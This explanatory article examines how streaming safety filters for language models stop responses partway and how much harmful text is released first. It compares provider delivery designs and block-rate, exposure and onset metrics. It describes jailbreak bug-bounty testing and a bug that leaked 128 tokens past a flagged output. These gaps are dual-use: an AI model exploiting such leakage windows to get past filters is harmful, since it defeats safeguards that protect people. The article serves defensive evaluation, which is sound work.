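# Measuring what a safety filter lets through when it stops a response partway

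## How a filter stops a response, and what the user has received by then

A safety filter for a language model is a program that reads the model's input, output, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Companies add filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model from the AI company Anthropic against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The model alone refused 14% of them, while the model and filters together refused more than 95%.

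Many filters work while the model is still writing, and can stop a response after part of it has reached the user. Some testers count such a response as a refusal. Others measure how early the filter stopped it, how much of a full harmful answer the released part contains, or what the model wrote, whether or not it reached the user. Interpreting any of these measurements requires knowing what the user had received when the filter stopped the response, which depends on how the service delivers text as well as on how good its filter is.

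### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. It produces them one at a time, each based on all the text before it. Chat services usually stream the response, sending tokens to the user as the model produces them, so the user can start reading before the response is finished.

Developers train models to decline some requests in their own words, with an apology, an explanation or perhaps an offer of something else. A block comes from a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden and does not write any of the answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers, a refusal written by the model arrives as a standard text response. When a classifier intervenes, the response has its stop reason field set to "refusal"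 and includes whatever text the service had sent by then. In Anthropic's sample response, the text breaks off after "Hello..".

An input filter reads the request before the model begins to answer, so if it blocks the request, the user receives none of the answer. An output filter reads the answer and can stop it. Sharma and colleagues used one of each, and their input filter also served to catch attempts to circumvent the output filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then reads the answer in batches of tokens together with the request, because some answers look harmless without the question. In a further version, a classifier that uses little compute reads all the traffic and passes about a tenth of it to one that uses more. An alarm from the first classifier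 doesn't block anything by itself, so counting alarms as blocks overstates how much the system blocks.

As a fallback, some services send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of returning nothing. A harmful request can therefore end in five ways. The right-hand column below follows Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, which documents the API that other programs use to call the company's models.

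| Ending | What the user receives | How Anthropic's API records it |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | A refusal in the model's own words | An ordinary text response |
| Block before any text | Nothing, or a notice | Stop reason "refusal", no content |
| Stopped response | The opening of an answer | Stop reason "refusal", partial content |
| Completed response | The whole answer | An ordinary text response |
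| Fallback | Another model's answer, in some cases after the opening of the first model's | A marker at the handoff, and the name of the model that answered |

An empty reply and a partial answer both have the stop reason "refusal", so a tester has to use the response's content and output token count to tell them apart. A model's polite refusal and a full harmful answer also have the same form in the record, so a person or a grading program has to read the text to distinguish them.

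Other services record these events differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for the filters on its Azure OpenAI service, a blocked prompt returns an error, while a filtered answer returns a normal response with the finish reason "content_filter". If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and only an error message inside the response indicates this. Careless counting would misclassify these responses, which are not evidence of what the filter would have done.

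### One response, token by token

In an invented example, a user asks for something forbidden, and the model begins an answer that would run to 600 tokens. The first 249 tokens give background that any textbook has. The first harmful detail comes at token 250, which is the onset.

A streaming filter is an output filter that scores a response after every token, as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate from the unfinished text whether the full response would be harmful. When the score passes a set threshold, their system blocks the output and stops the stream. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The score is 0.03 at token 100. At token 250 it is only 0.15, because one detail could still belong to a harmless explanation, but by token 270 it has risen to 0.4. Token 290 raises it to 0.6, so the system withholds that token and the model stops writing. The stream does not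 restart, even if the rest of the answer would have lowered the score.

The answer now falls into three parts:

- Tokens 1 to 289 are the released text, which the user has.
- Token 290 is withheld text. The model wrote it and the system did not deliver it.
- Tokens 291 to 600 are the unwritten remainder, which the model would have produced without the stop.

Withheld text exists at least briefly on the provider's machines, so a provider could store and examine it. The model never writes the remainder of the response, so a tester can only estimate it, usually by sending the same request with the filter off. Models seldom write the same answer twice, so this unfiltered answer only approximates the remainder.

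Leakage is the harmful content in the released text. In this case, it lies somewhere in the 40 tokens from 250 to 289. The number of tokens is a poor measure of harm, because those 40 might contain the one fact the user lacked, or only a heading and half a sentence. If the score had crossed the threshold at token 240, before the onset, the response would still count as stopped, but the leakage would be zero.

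### How services deliver the text

In the walk-through, the system checks every token before sending it. Many services do not, because checking takes time and users notice the delay.

The cautious approach is to hold text back until the filter has passed it. Microsoft does this by default on Azure. The service collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and then either releases the chunk or returns an error instead. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the same default for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, called synchronous mode. A customer can also turn streaming off. Azure then returns no content when it filters an answer, except in rare cases when it returns part of a longer response.

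A filter that checks output in batches can do so before or after the user receives each batch. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes both options for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Once a developer turns on filtering of streamed output, the toolkit by default checks chunks of 200 tokens, each along with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so that the filter can read sentences that cross the boundary. The stream_first setting controls whether the user gets the new tokens before or after the check, and the default is before. If a chunk then fails the check, the stream ends with an error message, but the user has already received the whole chunk. NVIDIA's "safety-first" example checks the tokens before sending them, using chunks of 300 tokens with 75 carried over. Its low-latency example keeps the default order and reduces the chunk to 50 tokens, which also limits how much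 flagged text the user can receive from a chunk but gives the filter less text to judge at a time.

Azure's Asynchronous Filter sends each token to the user immediately, without buffering, and checks the text with a delay. Microsoft guarantees the stop signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or some 250 tokens at the common estimate of four characters per token. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked stream, the user requests the lyrics of a well-known song, and the filter's report covers characters 65 to 1,056. Nearly a thousand characters had been sent before the stop. In 2024 the option was a preview for approved customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a more recent page, lists it as available to all customers, with the same 1,000-character window.

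Bedrock's asynchronous mode also sends text immediately, and after a detection it blocks only later chunks. AWS gives no figure for the lag, so a customer who wants one has to measure it.

The remaining option is to delete text after the user has seen it. Microsoft advises customers of the Asynchronous Filter to have their applications remove displayed text when a late signal arrives. This helps readers who would rather not have seen the passage, but it does little against someone who wants it, since a person can copy the text from the screen and a program calling the API can save everything it receives. Text that an application later deletes therefore still counts as released when measuring what the filter lets through.

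The table applies these designs to the invented answer, with the harm starting at token 250. We assume that a filter working in chunks recognises the harm in the chunk where it appears.

| Delivery design | Tokens released | Released from the onset on | Withheld | Unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each token, then send it | 289 | 40 | 1 | 310 |
| Check chunks of 200, then send them | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
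| Send chunks of 200, then check them (NeMo's default) | 400 | 151 | 0 | 200 |
| Send at once, with a signal within 1,000 characters (Azure's asynchronous option) | up to about 500 | up to about 250 | 0 | about 100 or more |

Each row represents one harmful request and one block. The exposure ranges from zero to perhaps 250 tokens, and most of that variation comes from settings a developer can adjust without changing the classifier.

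Even a filter that holds text back until it has been checked can let harmful material through. If the harmful material starts at token 190, the first chunk of 200 tokens contains only 11 tokens of it, and the filter might well pass the chunk. NeMo carries 50 tokens over to the next check, which would include those 11, but the user would already have them.

### The 128-token error

Sharma and colleagues designed their system to stop a response when a filter flagged it, but for a time it did not. To test their filters, they invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team estimated from usage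 logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. They report that nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers, as judged by a grader with a list of expected points.

One submission at first looked like an exception. The team then found a bug in the software around the classifier that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. They attributed the result to the infrastructure rather than to a weakness in the classifier, and concluded that testers must attack the deployment as well as the filter.

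This is a fair verdict on the classifier, because it had raised the flag, but the result is less favorable for the system as a whole. In the invented example, where the flag came at token 290, the same error could have extended the released text to token 417, increasing the amount released after the onset from 40 tokens to 168. A log of the classifier's decisions would have shown nothing wrong. Only a record of the text as received shows this kind of error, and a tester who computes leakage from the position of the flag assumes there is no such error.

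The 128-token overrun that Anthropic treated as a bug would be within specification for both Azure and NeMo. Azure's asynchronous option is designed to allow about twice as much text after a violation, and NeMo's default can release a full chunk of 200 tokens before any check. The stakes differ, however, because a few extra sentences matter less in Azure's standard categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) than they might in instructions for a weapon.

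### What Claude Fable 5 does on a block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for vetted partners with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to distil the model (to train another model on its outputs), and for work on frontier AI development. What followed when one of them triggered depended on the product:

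- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request went automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, at that time Opus 4.8, and the app told the user which model had taken over.
- In the Messages API, the request ended in a block by default, and the response gave a reason with a category. Developers could write their own retry or opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback to Opus was automatic and developers could not configure it.

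The first version of the safeguard on frontier AI development worked differently, but Anthropic had changed it to a fallback like the others by 11 June, two days after the launch.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government placed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier. When a request is blocked, the user still receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

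The API has changed more since then, but a developer who doesn't set a fallback still gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for the launch, names Opus 4.8 as the fallback model in its sample code. A developer can now write "default" instead, and Anthropic picks a model according to the category of the block. If the category has no recommended fallback, the developer still gets the refusal. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted substitutes for Fable 5. It doesn't list the newer Opus 5.5, so "the most recent Opus model" no longer describes what an API user gets. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* exempted every refusal that arrived before any output from charges. Anthropic now bills for such refusals in three categories, including biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards.

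When the classifier stops a response partway, the text released currently depends on how the response is delivered. With streaming on and a fallback set, the text already sent stays in place, and the second model continues from it in the same stream, with a marker where the two models' text joins. With streaming off, the API leaves out the first model's partial text, and the second model answers without having seen it. The usage record still shows how many tokens the first model produced, so a tester can tell how much text Anthropic withheld, but not what it contained. Without a fallback, Anthropic tells developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it, but a user who wrote the application can ignore this advice.

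A fallback can also mislead a tester about which model is under test. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity evaluations because Opus 4.8 answers once the classifiers trigger. For about an hour after one fallback in a conversation, the API can send later requests that allow a fallback straight to the substitute, with no block and no marker in the text. Someone who asks ten harmful questions in one conversation and grades the ten answers may be grading Fable 5 once and Opus nine times. A tester has to check the model name on every response to know which model answered.

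## Counting every block as a refusal

The simplest way to score a stopped response is to count it as a refusal. A tester sends a set of harmful requests and calculates the block rate by dividing the number that end in a block by the number sent. This rate ignores any text the service released before the block, so a response cut off after 289 tokens counts the same as an empty one.

Testers have good reasons to count every block as a refusal. The user asked for a full answer and did not get one. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model seriously helps a non-expert towards a weapon only if it gives reliable, detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of the questions the project raises. Someone who collects only the openings of answers, each ending near the point where the dangerous part begins, has much less than that.

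Counting blocks also saves a lot of grading, although someone still has to read the responses that no filter stopped. To judge a fragment, a tester needs a specialist or a list of the points that a full answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues drew up their lists from the answers of a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse, and outside testers rarely have access to one. Graders also make mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues found that theirs had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information someone could act on. A stop reason is harder to dispute, and a tester can log it without reading or storing dangerous text.

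The rule also works across products. Services deliver text and word their refusals differently, but a tester can check whether a request to any of them ended in a block. Outside testers often have no more detailed information, since some services return only an error code.

DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes a test in which a language model judges whether an AI agent declined a harmful request. When the test software passes the harmful prompt to the judge, a content filter sometimes rejects it and returns an error. DataRobot marks these cases as inconclusive because the filter stopped the judge, and the agent may or may not have refused. Software that counted every error as a refusal would overstate how often the agent refused.

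### What the published figures count

The 95% and 14% in *Constitutional Classifiers* come from 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques that had not been used to vary the classifiers' training data. Sharma and colleagues measured how many attempts succeeded and reported the rest as refused or blocked. An attempt succeeded if the response was not a refusal, covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer (and at least two), and answered the question according to a final grader. By this test, 86% of attempts succeeded against the model alone and fewer than 5% against the model with filters.

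The 95% includes refusals by the model and answers with too little detail to pass the grader, as well as blocks by the filter. The 14% includes no blocks, because the model in that test had no filter.

The main test ran the filters on complete outputs, so a flagged response counted as blocked no matter how late a streaming filter would have stopped it. The team checked this problem in an appendix, using about 10,000 complete outputs, of which the system blocked 96.70%. They took the responses that only the output filter had caught and cut each one at the token where its score first crossed the threshold. A language model compared what was left with a helpful-only answer and judged 117 of the shortened responses harmful.

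Sharma and colleagues report this as 1.17% of attempts. Counting those 117 as failures would lower the blocked share from 96.70% to about 95.5%, which is a small change for the system as a whole. It could still change how we judge the output filter, because the roughly 9,670 blocks include requests that the input filter rejected before any text was released. If the output filter had made only a tenth of the blocks, 12% of its stops would have come too late.

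Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, applied the same idea to many more filters. They scored the whole chain of prompt filter, model and output filter, because earlier studies had mostly tested jailbreaks on models without filters. They used 417 harmful requests, seven models, ten published jailbreak methods and six filters. In their formal definition, an attack succeeds only if the prompt and the output both pass the filter and a judge finds the output harmful.

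The study's main results report a simpler figure, the pass rate, which is the share of harmful requests where the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the output. No judge scores the responses, so a request also passes if the model answered it harmlessly. For some of the more resistant models, the pass rate is higher than the attack's success rate without a filter.

The table shows pass rates for the TAP attack on the open model Mistral-7B. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The last column comes from a separate test on ordinary requests without a jailbreak.

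| Filter | Harmful requests that passed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 28% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a filter | 1% | 14% |

A block rate means little without the matching figure for harmless requests. PromptGuard ranks second of the six filters in the first column of figures because it flagged everything, including every harmless request. The filters in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme had a milder form of this problem and would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to the company's chat service. The later version, which produced the 95%, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic.

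A block rate also depends on the attacks the tester tried. When Xin and colleagues let the same attack adapt to OpenAI's filter, its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%. With no filter, the rate was 97.6%.

In this study's definition, the filter returns the output unchanged, a prepared message, or nothing, so the definition doesn't cover text released before a block. This fits a service that holds back the whole answer until the filter has checked it. On a service that streams, the same filter with the same pass rate could let users see part of an answer before blocking the rest.

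Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which ranks models based on refusals. The company, which benchmarks AI models, combined four public tests with one of its own and limited them to harms that almost everyone condemns. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refused everything would rank first on that measure, so the index averages the refusal rate with the share of harmless requests the model answers, giving refusals more weight.

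One of the five tests, FORTRESS-AA, is named after a benchmark that scores the risk of a response's content rather than counting refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, each paired with a harmless one. To produce the risk score, a panel of language models grades every response against a rubric written for that prompt.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where a refusal can come from the model or from a filter. It runs open-weights models, which anyone can download, on local machines with no filter. Both setups match what a determined attacker would face, but the refusal rate then describes a whole product for proprietary models and only the model for open-weights ones. Its launch article separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which helps but cannot fully recover the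 model's own behaviour. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before the model sees them, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40. The product's refusal rate is 90%. The model refused 75% of the requests it saw, but we don't know how many of the other 60 it would have refused.

The index's definition of a refusal rate does not settle what to do with a response that the API blocks halfway through.

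### Harm per request and harm per response shown

A tester can also count the harmful responses that got through. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines two rates based on this count. Harmful exposure is the number of harmful responses shown divided by all requests. The harmful-response rate is the same number divided by the responses shown, which leaves out blocked requests.

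The paper, by researchers at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, uses harmful exposure as its main safety measure. According to the paper, blocking more traffic can mechanically improve the harmful-response rate. That is true only if the extra blocks remove harmful responses.

Suppose a model answers 100 requests, and 10 of the answers are harmful. With no filter, harmful exposure and the harmful-response rate are both 10%. Now add a filter that blocks 20 harmless answers and misses all the harmful ones. Harmful exposure stays at 10%, since users still see 10 harmful answers from 100 requests. The harmful-response rate rises to 12.5%, since 10 of the 80 remaining answers are harmful.

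A filter that blocks half the answers at random would be expected to leave 5 harmful answers among the 50 shown. Harmful exposure falls to 5%, while the harmful-response rate stays at 10%. Indiscriminate blocking therefore improves harmful exposure, which reaches zero if the filter blocks everything. More blocking lowers the harmful-response rate only when the extra blocks hit harmful answers more often than random blocking would. If the number of harmful answers shown stays fixed, blocking fewer harmless answers lowers the rate by increasing the total shown.

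The study's results follow this pattern. Hu and colleagues tested Microsoft's filter on 1,250 conversations, and people labelled every response. The prompts were written by hand and deliberately included many harmful ones. The counts below come from the rates they report.

| Arrangement | Requests blocked | Harmful responses shown | Harmful exposure | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
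| No filter | 0 | 46 | 3.68% | 3.68% |
| Filter on responses | 120 | 30 | 2.40% | 2.65% |
| Filter on responses, with rewriting | 3 | 30 | 2.40% | 2.41% |
| Filter on prompts | 622 | 16 | 1.28% | 2.55% |
| Filters on both | 651 | 12 | 0.96% | 2.00% |

In the third arrangement, a second model rewrites each flagged response, and the filter checks the new version before the user sees it. Users saw the same 30 harmful responses as they did without rewriting. The harmful-response rate still fell from 2.65% to 2.41%, because rewriting added 117 harmless responses to the denominator. A developer who quoted only that rate could present the drop as a safety improvement, although rewriting had made the product more useful but no safer.

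Moving the filter from responses to prompts nearly halved harmful exposure but barely changed the harmful-response rate, since it also blocked about half of all requests. Users were better protected but got far fewer useful responses, so Hu and colleagues report harmful exposure alongside usefulness, the share of requests that end in a harmless and relevant response. Usefulness fell from 86% with the filter on responses to 48% with the filter on prompts.

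The table also shows that the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm a filter prevents. The response filter blocked 120 responses, but the number of harmful responses fell only from 46 to 30, so 104 of the blocks removed responses that people had labelled harmless. Many of the prompts were harmful, but the model had often handled them safely without the filter. On a test made up of harmful requests, blocking these harmless responses would count as a success.

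In all of these figures, a response is either shown or blocked, and Hu and colleagues do not measure partial release. Someone applying their measure to a streaming service has to decide whether to count stopped responses as shown or blocked. If 100 requests produce 4 complete harmful answers and another 10 that the filter stops after the harmful content begins, harmful exposure is 4% if the stopped responses count as blocked and 14% if they count as shown.

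### The same block on a capability test

The questions on a capability test are harmless, and a block counts against the model. Testers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide how heavily to count each block. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers flagged many ordinary science test questions. Testers could accept the answer from the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, or score the question as a failure.

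Artificial Analysis accepted the fallback answers in its Intelligence Index, a general capability ranking separate from the Safety Index. The fallback answered roughly 8% of the tasks, and Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9. That score reflects the combination of two models that a user with the fallback switched on would get.

Another testing company, Vals AI, published results under both rules. Fable 5's overall score was 75.14% with fallback answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and it dropped from second place to 94th. Fallback answers from Opus 4.8 had evidently supplied about 38 of the 93 points. The overall score barely changed because the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects.

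Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, separates the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those in which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% in the first group and 17.6% in the second. The first figure comes closer to measuring Fable 5 itself, but it covers only the tasks that the filters allowed, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Each of these rules is reasonable on its own, but problems arise when a developer combines a safety score from one with a capability score from another. With no fallback, a block ends the request, so the developer can count it as a refusal but must also report the capability score of 55.56%. With a fallback, the developer can report 93.18%, but a harmful request that Fable 5's filter blocks also goes to Opus 4.8, so a safety tester has to grade Opus 4.8's response. Someone choosing a product needs both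 scores from the same configuration.

### Stops at the first word and at the last

The main objection to the block rate is that it counts a stop at the first word the same as a stop at the last. In the invented answer of 600 tokens, a filter that stops the response before token 2 shows the user one token, and a filter that stops it before token 600 shows 599, but each scores one block. Adding a figure for harmless requests does not help, because neither figure measures when the filter stopped the response.

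Defenders of the block rate can reply that this problem does not arise for input filters. An input filter releases nothing when it blocks a request, so its block rate equals the share of requests it blocks without leakage.

In practice, much of the blocking happens before the model starts to answer. Sharma and colleagues tested their defences on a sample of prompts from the bug-bounty programme, adding one defence at a time. About 14% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 2% once they added an input filter, and 0.5% once they added an output filter as well. With the filters added in that order, the input filter accounts for 12 points of the 13.5-point drop. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, GradSafe checks only prompts, so its blocks can never follow a partial answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, though on Agents' Last Exam the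 switch to Opus 4.8 could come in the middle of a task.

The objection still applies to output filters, and many systems use both kinds. A tester can find out how much it matters by reporting blocks that returned no text separately from blocks that returned partial text. Suppose a system blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests. If 90 of those blocks returned no text, at most 5 could have leaked anything. If only 10 returned no text, as many as 85 could have.

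## Judging a filter by how early it stops

When a blocked response still returns some text, the stopping point is the easiest thing to compare. If harm grows with the amount of text the user receives, a filter that stops responses at token 30 protects people better than one that stops them at token 300. A tester can make this comparison with a token count, without a grader, a list of key points or a helpful-only model.

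Testers usually get the count by replaying complete, stored responses already labeled harmful or harmless through the filter, and noting where it would have stopped each one. This lets them test every filter on the same text without having to elicit harmful answers from a live service.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report how far into a response a filter stops it, and the best filters in them stop most harmful responses near the beginning. A stop that early may come before the response contains anything harmful. It could be a correct prediction of harm or a false alarm that happened to fall on a harmful response, depending on what the filter has learned to predict.

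### Predicting harm from an unfinished answer

A classifier trained only on complete responses makes many mistakes on unfinished ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to classify complete responses. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when run on the complete text, and 36.8% when run after every token on the text so far.

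Part of that increase comes from repeated checks, because each check is another chance for a false alarm, and a single false alarm can stop the response. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the filter would stop 15% of harmless responses after 16 checks and 80% after 160. Checks on the same growing text are far from independent, so the real rate climbs more slowly. The rest comes from training the classifier only on complete texts.

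Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their output filter on prefixes. A prefix is the part of a response from its first token up to some later point, so a response of T tokens has T prefixes. Write pₜ for the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete response is harmful, and y for that response's label, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training adjusts the filter to make this loss as small as possible:

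L = λN + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong estimates. It equals −log pₜ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 for either kind of response, while an estimate of 0.99 on a harmless response gives 4.6. N is the ordinary penalty for poor next-token predictions. Sharma and colleagues add it, with a weight λ, to keep the filter from fitting the labels too closely.

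This loss gives every prefix the label of the whole response, so "The" at the start of a harmful answer is labeled 1, although the word itself is harmless. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object in *Predict, Don't React* that such labels mark generic openings as unsafe. The objection is weaker if the training data is large and varied, because "The" also opens many harmless answers, where its label is 0. The estimate with the lowest total loss is then the share of answers beginning with "The" that are harmful. The estimates could be badly off if there is little data or if the harmful examples all open in a similar style. Kavumba and colleagues' own filter, StreamGuard, is trained on the average harmfulness of several sampled continuations of each prefix, which is a less noisy target.

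A filter's raw score can rise and fall during a response, but a stop is final. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues also set pₜ to a running maximum, the highest raw score so far. Suppose a harmless response of 600 tokens has a raw score of 0.05 everywhere except at token 290, where it jumps to 0.6. With raw scores, the BCE terms add up to about 32, and the jump contributes less than 1. With the running maximum, every prefix from token 290 on has an estimate of 0.6, and the total is about 300. A brief false alarm therefore adds more to the loss the more text it would have cut off. On a harmful response, a high score also lowers the loss at every later prefix, so training favours raising the score early.

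The running maximum has a drawback, since only the highest-scoring token passes a correction back to the filter, and this can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the raw scores and shift gradually to the maximum:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × raw score at t + ω × highest raw score up to t

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Other developers train filters to judge only the text written so far. Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba's open filter, looks for the point where a response first becomes unsafe. In its training data, every prefix that ends before that point is labeled safe, and every later one is labeled unsafe or controversial. Kavumba and colleagues give the example of an answer that has begun to explain how to build a bomb but has not yet named a step. A filter of this kind may correctly label it safe, while a forecasting filter should give it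 a high score.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a filter trained on a narrower forecast. It reads the internal states of the model that is writing the answer, and one part of it estimates whether harm will begin within the next H tokens. If harm begins at token o, the label at token t is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise. In the invented answer from the first section, where the harm begins at token 250, the labels would be positive from token 218 to 250 if H were 32. A stop at token 100 would be an error for this filter and for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but it could be a success for the filter of Sharma and colleagues.

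Training on prefixes makes a filter stop responses earlier. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their filter on complete responses only and another on complete responses and prefixes. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the first version caught 54% of harmful responses at the first sentence and the second caught 83%. This comparison covers only harmful responses, so the second version may have caught more partly because it flags more responses of any kind.

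### Where the harm begins

A tester needs to know the onset to judge whether a stop came early or late, and people can disagree about where the onset is. The datasets behind the published figures use different methods to locate it.

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 responses. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the team dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole response. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful words. The team had tried two other methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but found neither reliable. Under the rule they chose, the onset is in effect the first noun, verb or adjective of the first harmful sentence. If that sentence opens with "The next step", the onset falls on "next", even though the word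 itself is harmless.

Yu and colleagues looked for the earliest sentence that contains evidence of harm and checked a subset of the labels by hand. They added a third label, "uncertain", for text with signs of risk but too little evidence for a firm judgment. In their streaming tests, the filter stops the response at either "uncertain" or "unsafe", which helps it stop early.

The test set that Kavumba and colleagues used, from the makers of Qwen3Guard, marks a sentence rather than an exact token. The most direct labels come from *NExT-Guard* (2026), for which Fang, Chen and colleagues had people mark the individual tokens that carried explicit harmful content in 300 responses. They took the first marked token as the onset. They chose these responses because the harmful passages were easy to locate.

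The first noun of a sentence can easily come 20 tokens before the sentence ends, so the timings of two filters can't be compared directly if they were measured against different sets of labels.

### The same stop under different measures

The table below applies the published measures to the invented 600-token answer, with the filter stopping at three points. We assume every sentence has 20 tokens, so the harm begins in the 13th sentence, which ends at token 260.

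| Measure | Stop at token 40 | Stop at token 255 | Stop at token 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the response seen by the filter | 6.7% | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Sentence of first detection | 2nd | 13th | 15th |
| Detected within two sentences | Yes | No | No |
| On time, late or missed | On time | On time | Late |
| Triggered within 64 tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens the user never received | 561 | 346 | 311 |
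| Tokens released from the onset on | 0 | 5 | 40 |

The measure in the last row is the closest to leakage, but it requires a label that marks the onset at a single token. The other six measures require less, but five of them give similar results for stops at tokens 255 and 290, even though the stop at token 255 released an eighth as much text after the onset.

Li and colleagues' filter, the Streaming Content Monitor, stopped harmful responses an average of 18% of the way through. It stopped about half of them within the first tenth and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. The largest version of the filter caught 97.2% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones, far better than the classifier trained only on complete responses.

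A share depends on the length of text that the user never received. If the full answer in the invented example had been 1,200 tokens long, the stop at token 290 would count as 24% instead of 48%, even though the user received the same text. In a real case, Yu and colleagues' filter, SentGuard, used 26.7% of the tokens in harmful responses from the BeaverTails test set but only 4.7% on WildGuardTest. Yet it read about the same number of tokens per response, roughly 23 on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest. These counts are estimates from the average savings of 64 and 451 tokens per response. Averages don't convert exactly, but most of the difference in share clearly comes from the longer responses in WildGuardTest. On a live service, a tester can only estimate the share, because the rest of the response is never generated.

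*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports results for a filter that reads the internal states of the model it protects. Of the unsafe responses the filter detected, 86.3% crossed the threshold within the first tenth of their length, and 92.3% within the first fifth. These percentages leave out the responses the filter missed. If a filter detected 80% of unsafe responses, for example, 86.3% of those would be 69% of all unsafe responses.

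Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the response. Detection within k sentences is the share of all harmful responses that the filter flags by the kth sentence, so missed responses lower this share. The mean first detection sentence is the average position of the first alarm, excluding missed responses. The streaming false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the filter flags at any point. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences, with a mean first detection at sentence 1.72 and a streaming false-positive rate of 7.41%.

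On WildGuardTest, the results were as follows.

| Filter | Within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | Mean first detection | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 2.58 | 4.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 9.24 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 8.25 | 7.9% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 59.9% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 11.34 | 14.8% |
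| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 13.18 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, used as a filter | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 8.22 | 16.3% |

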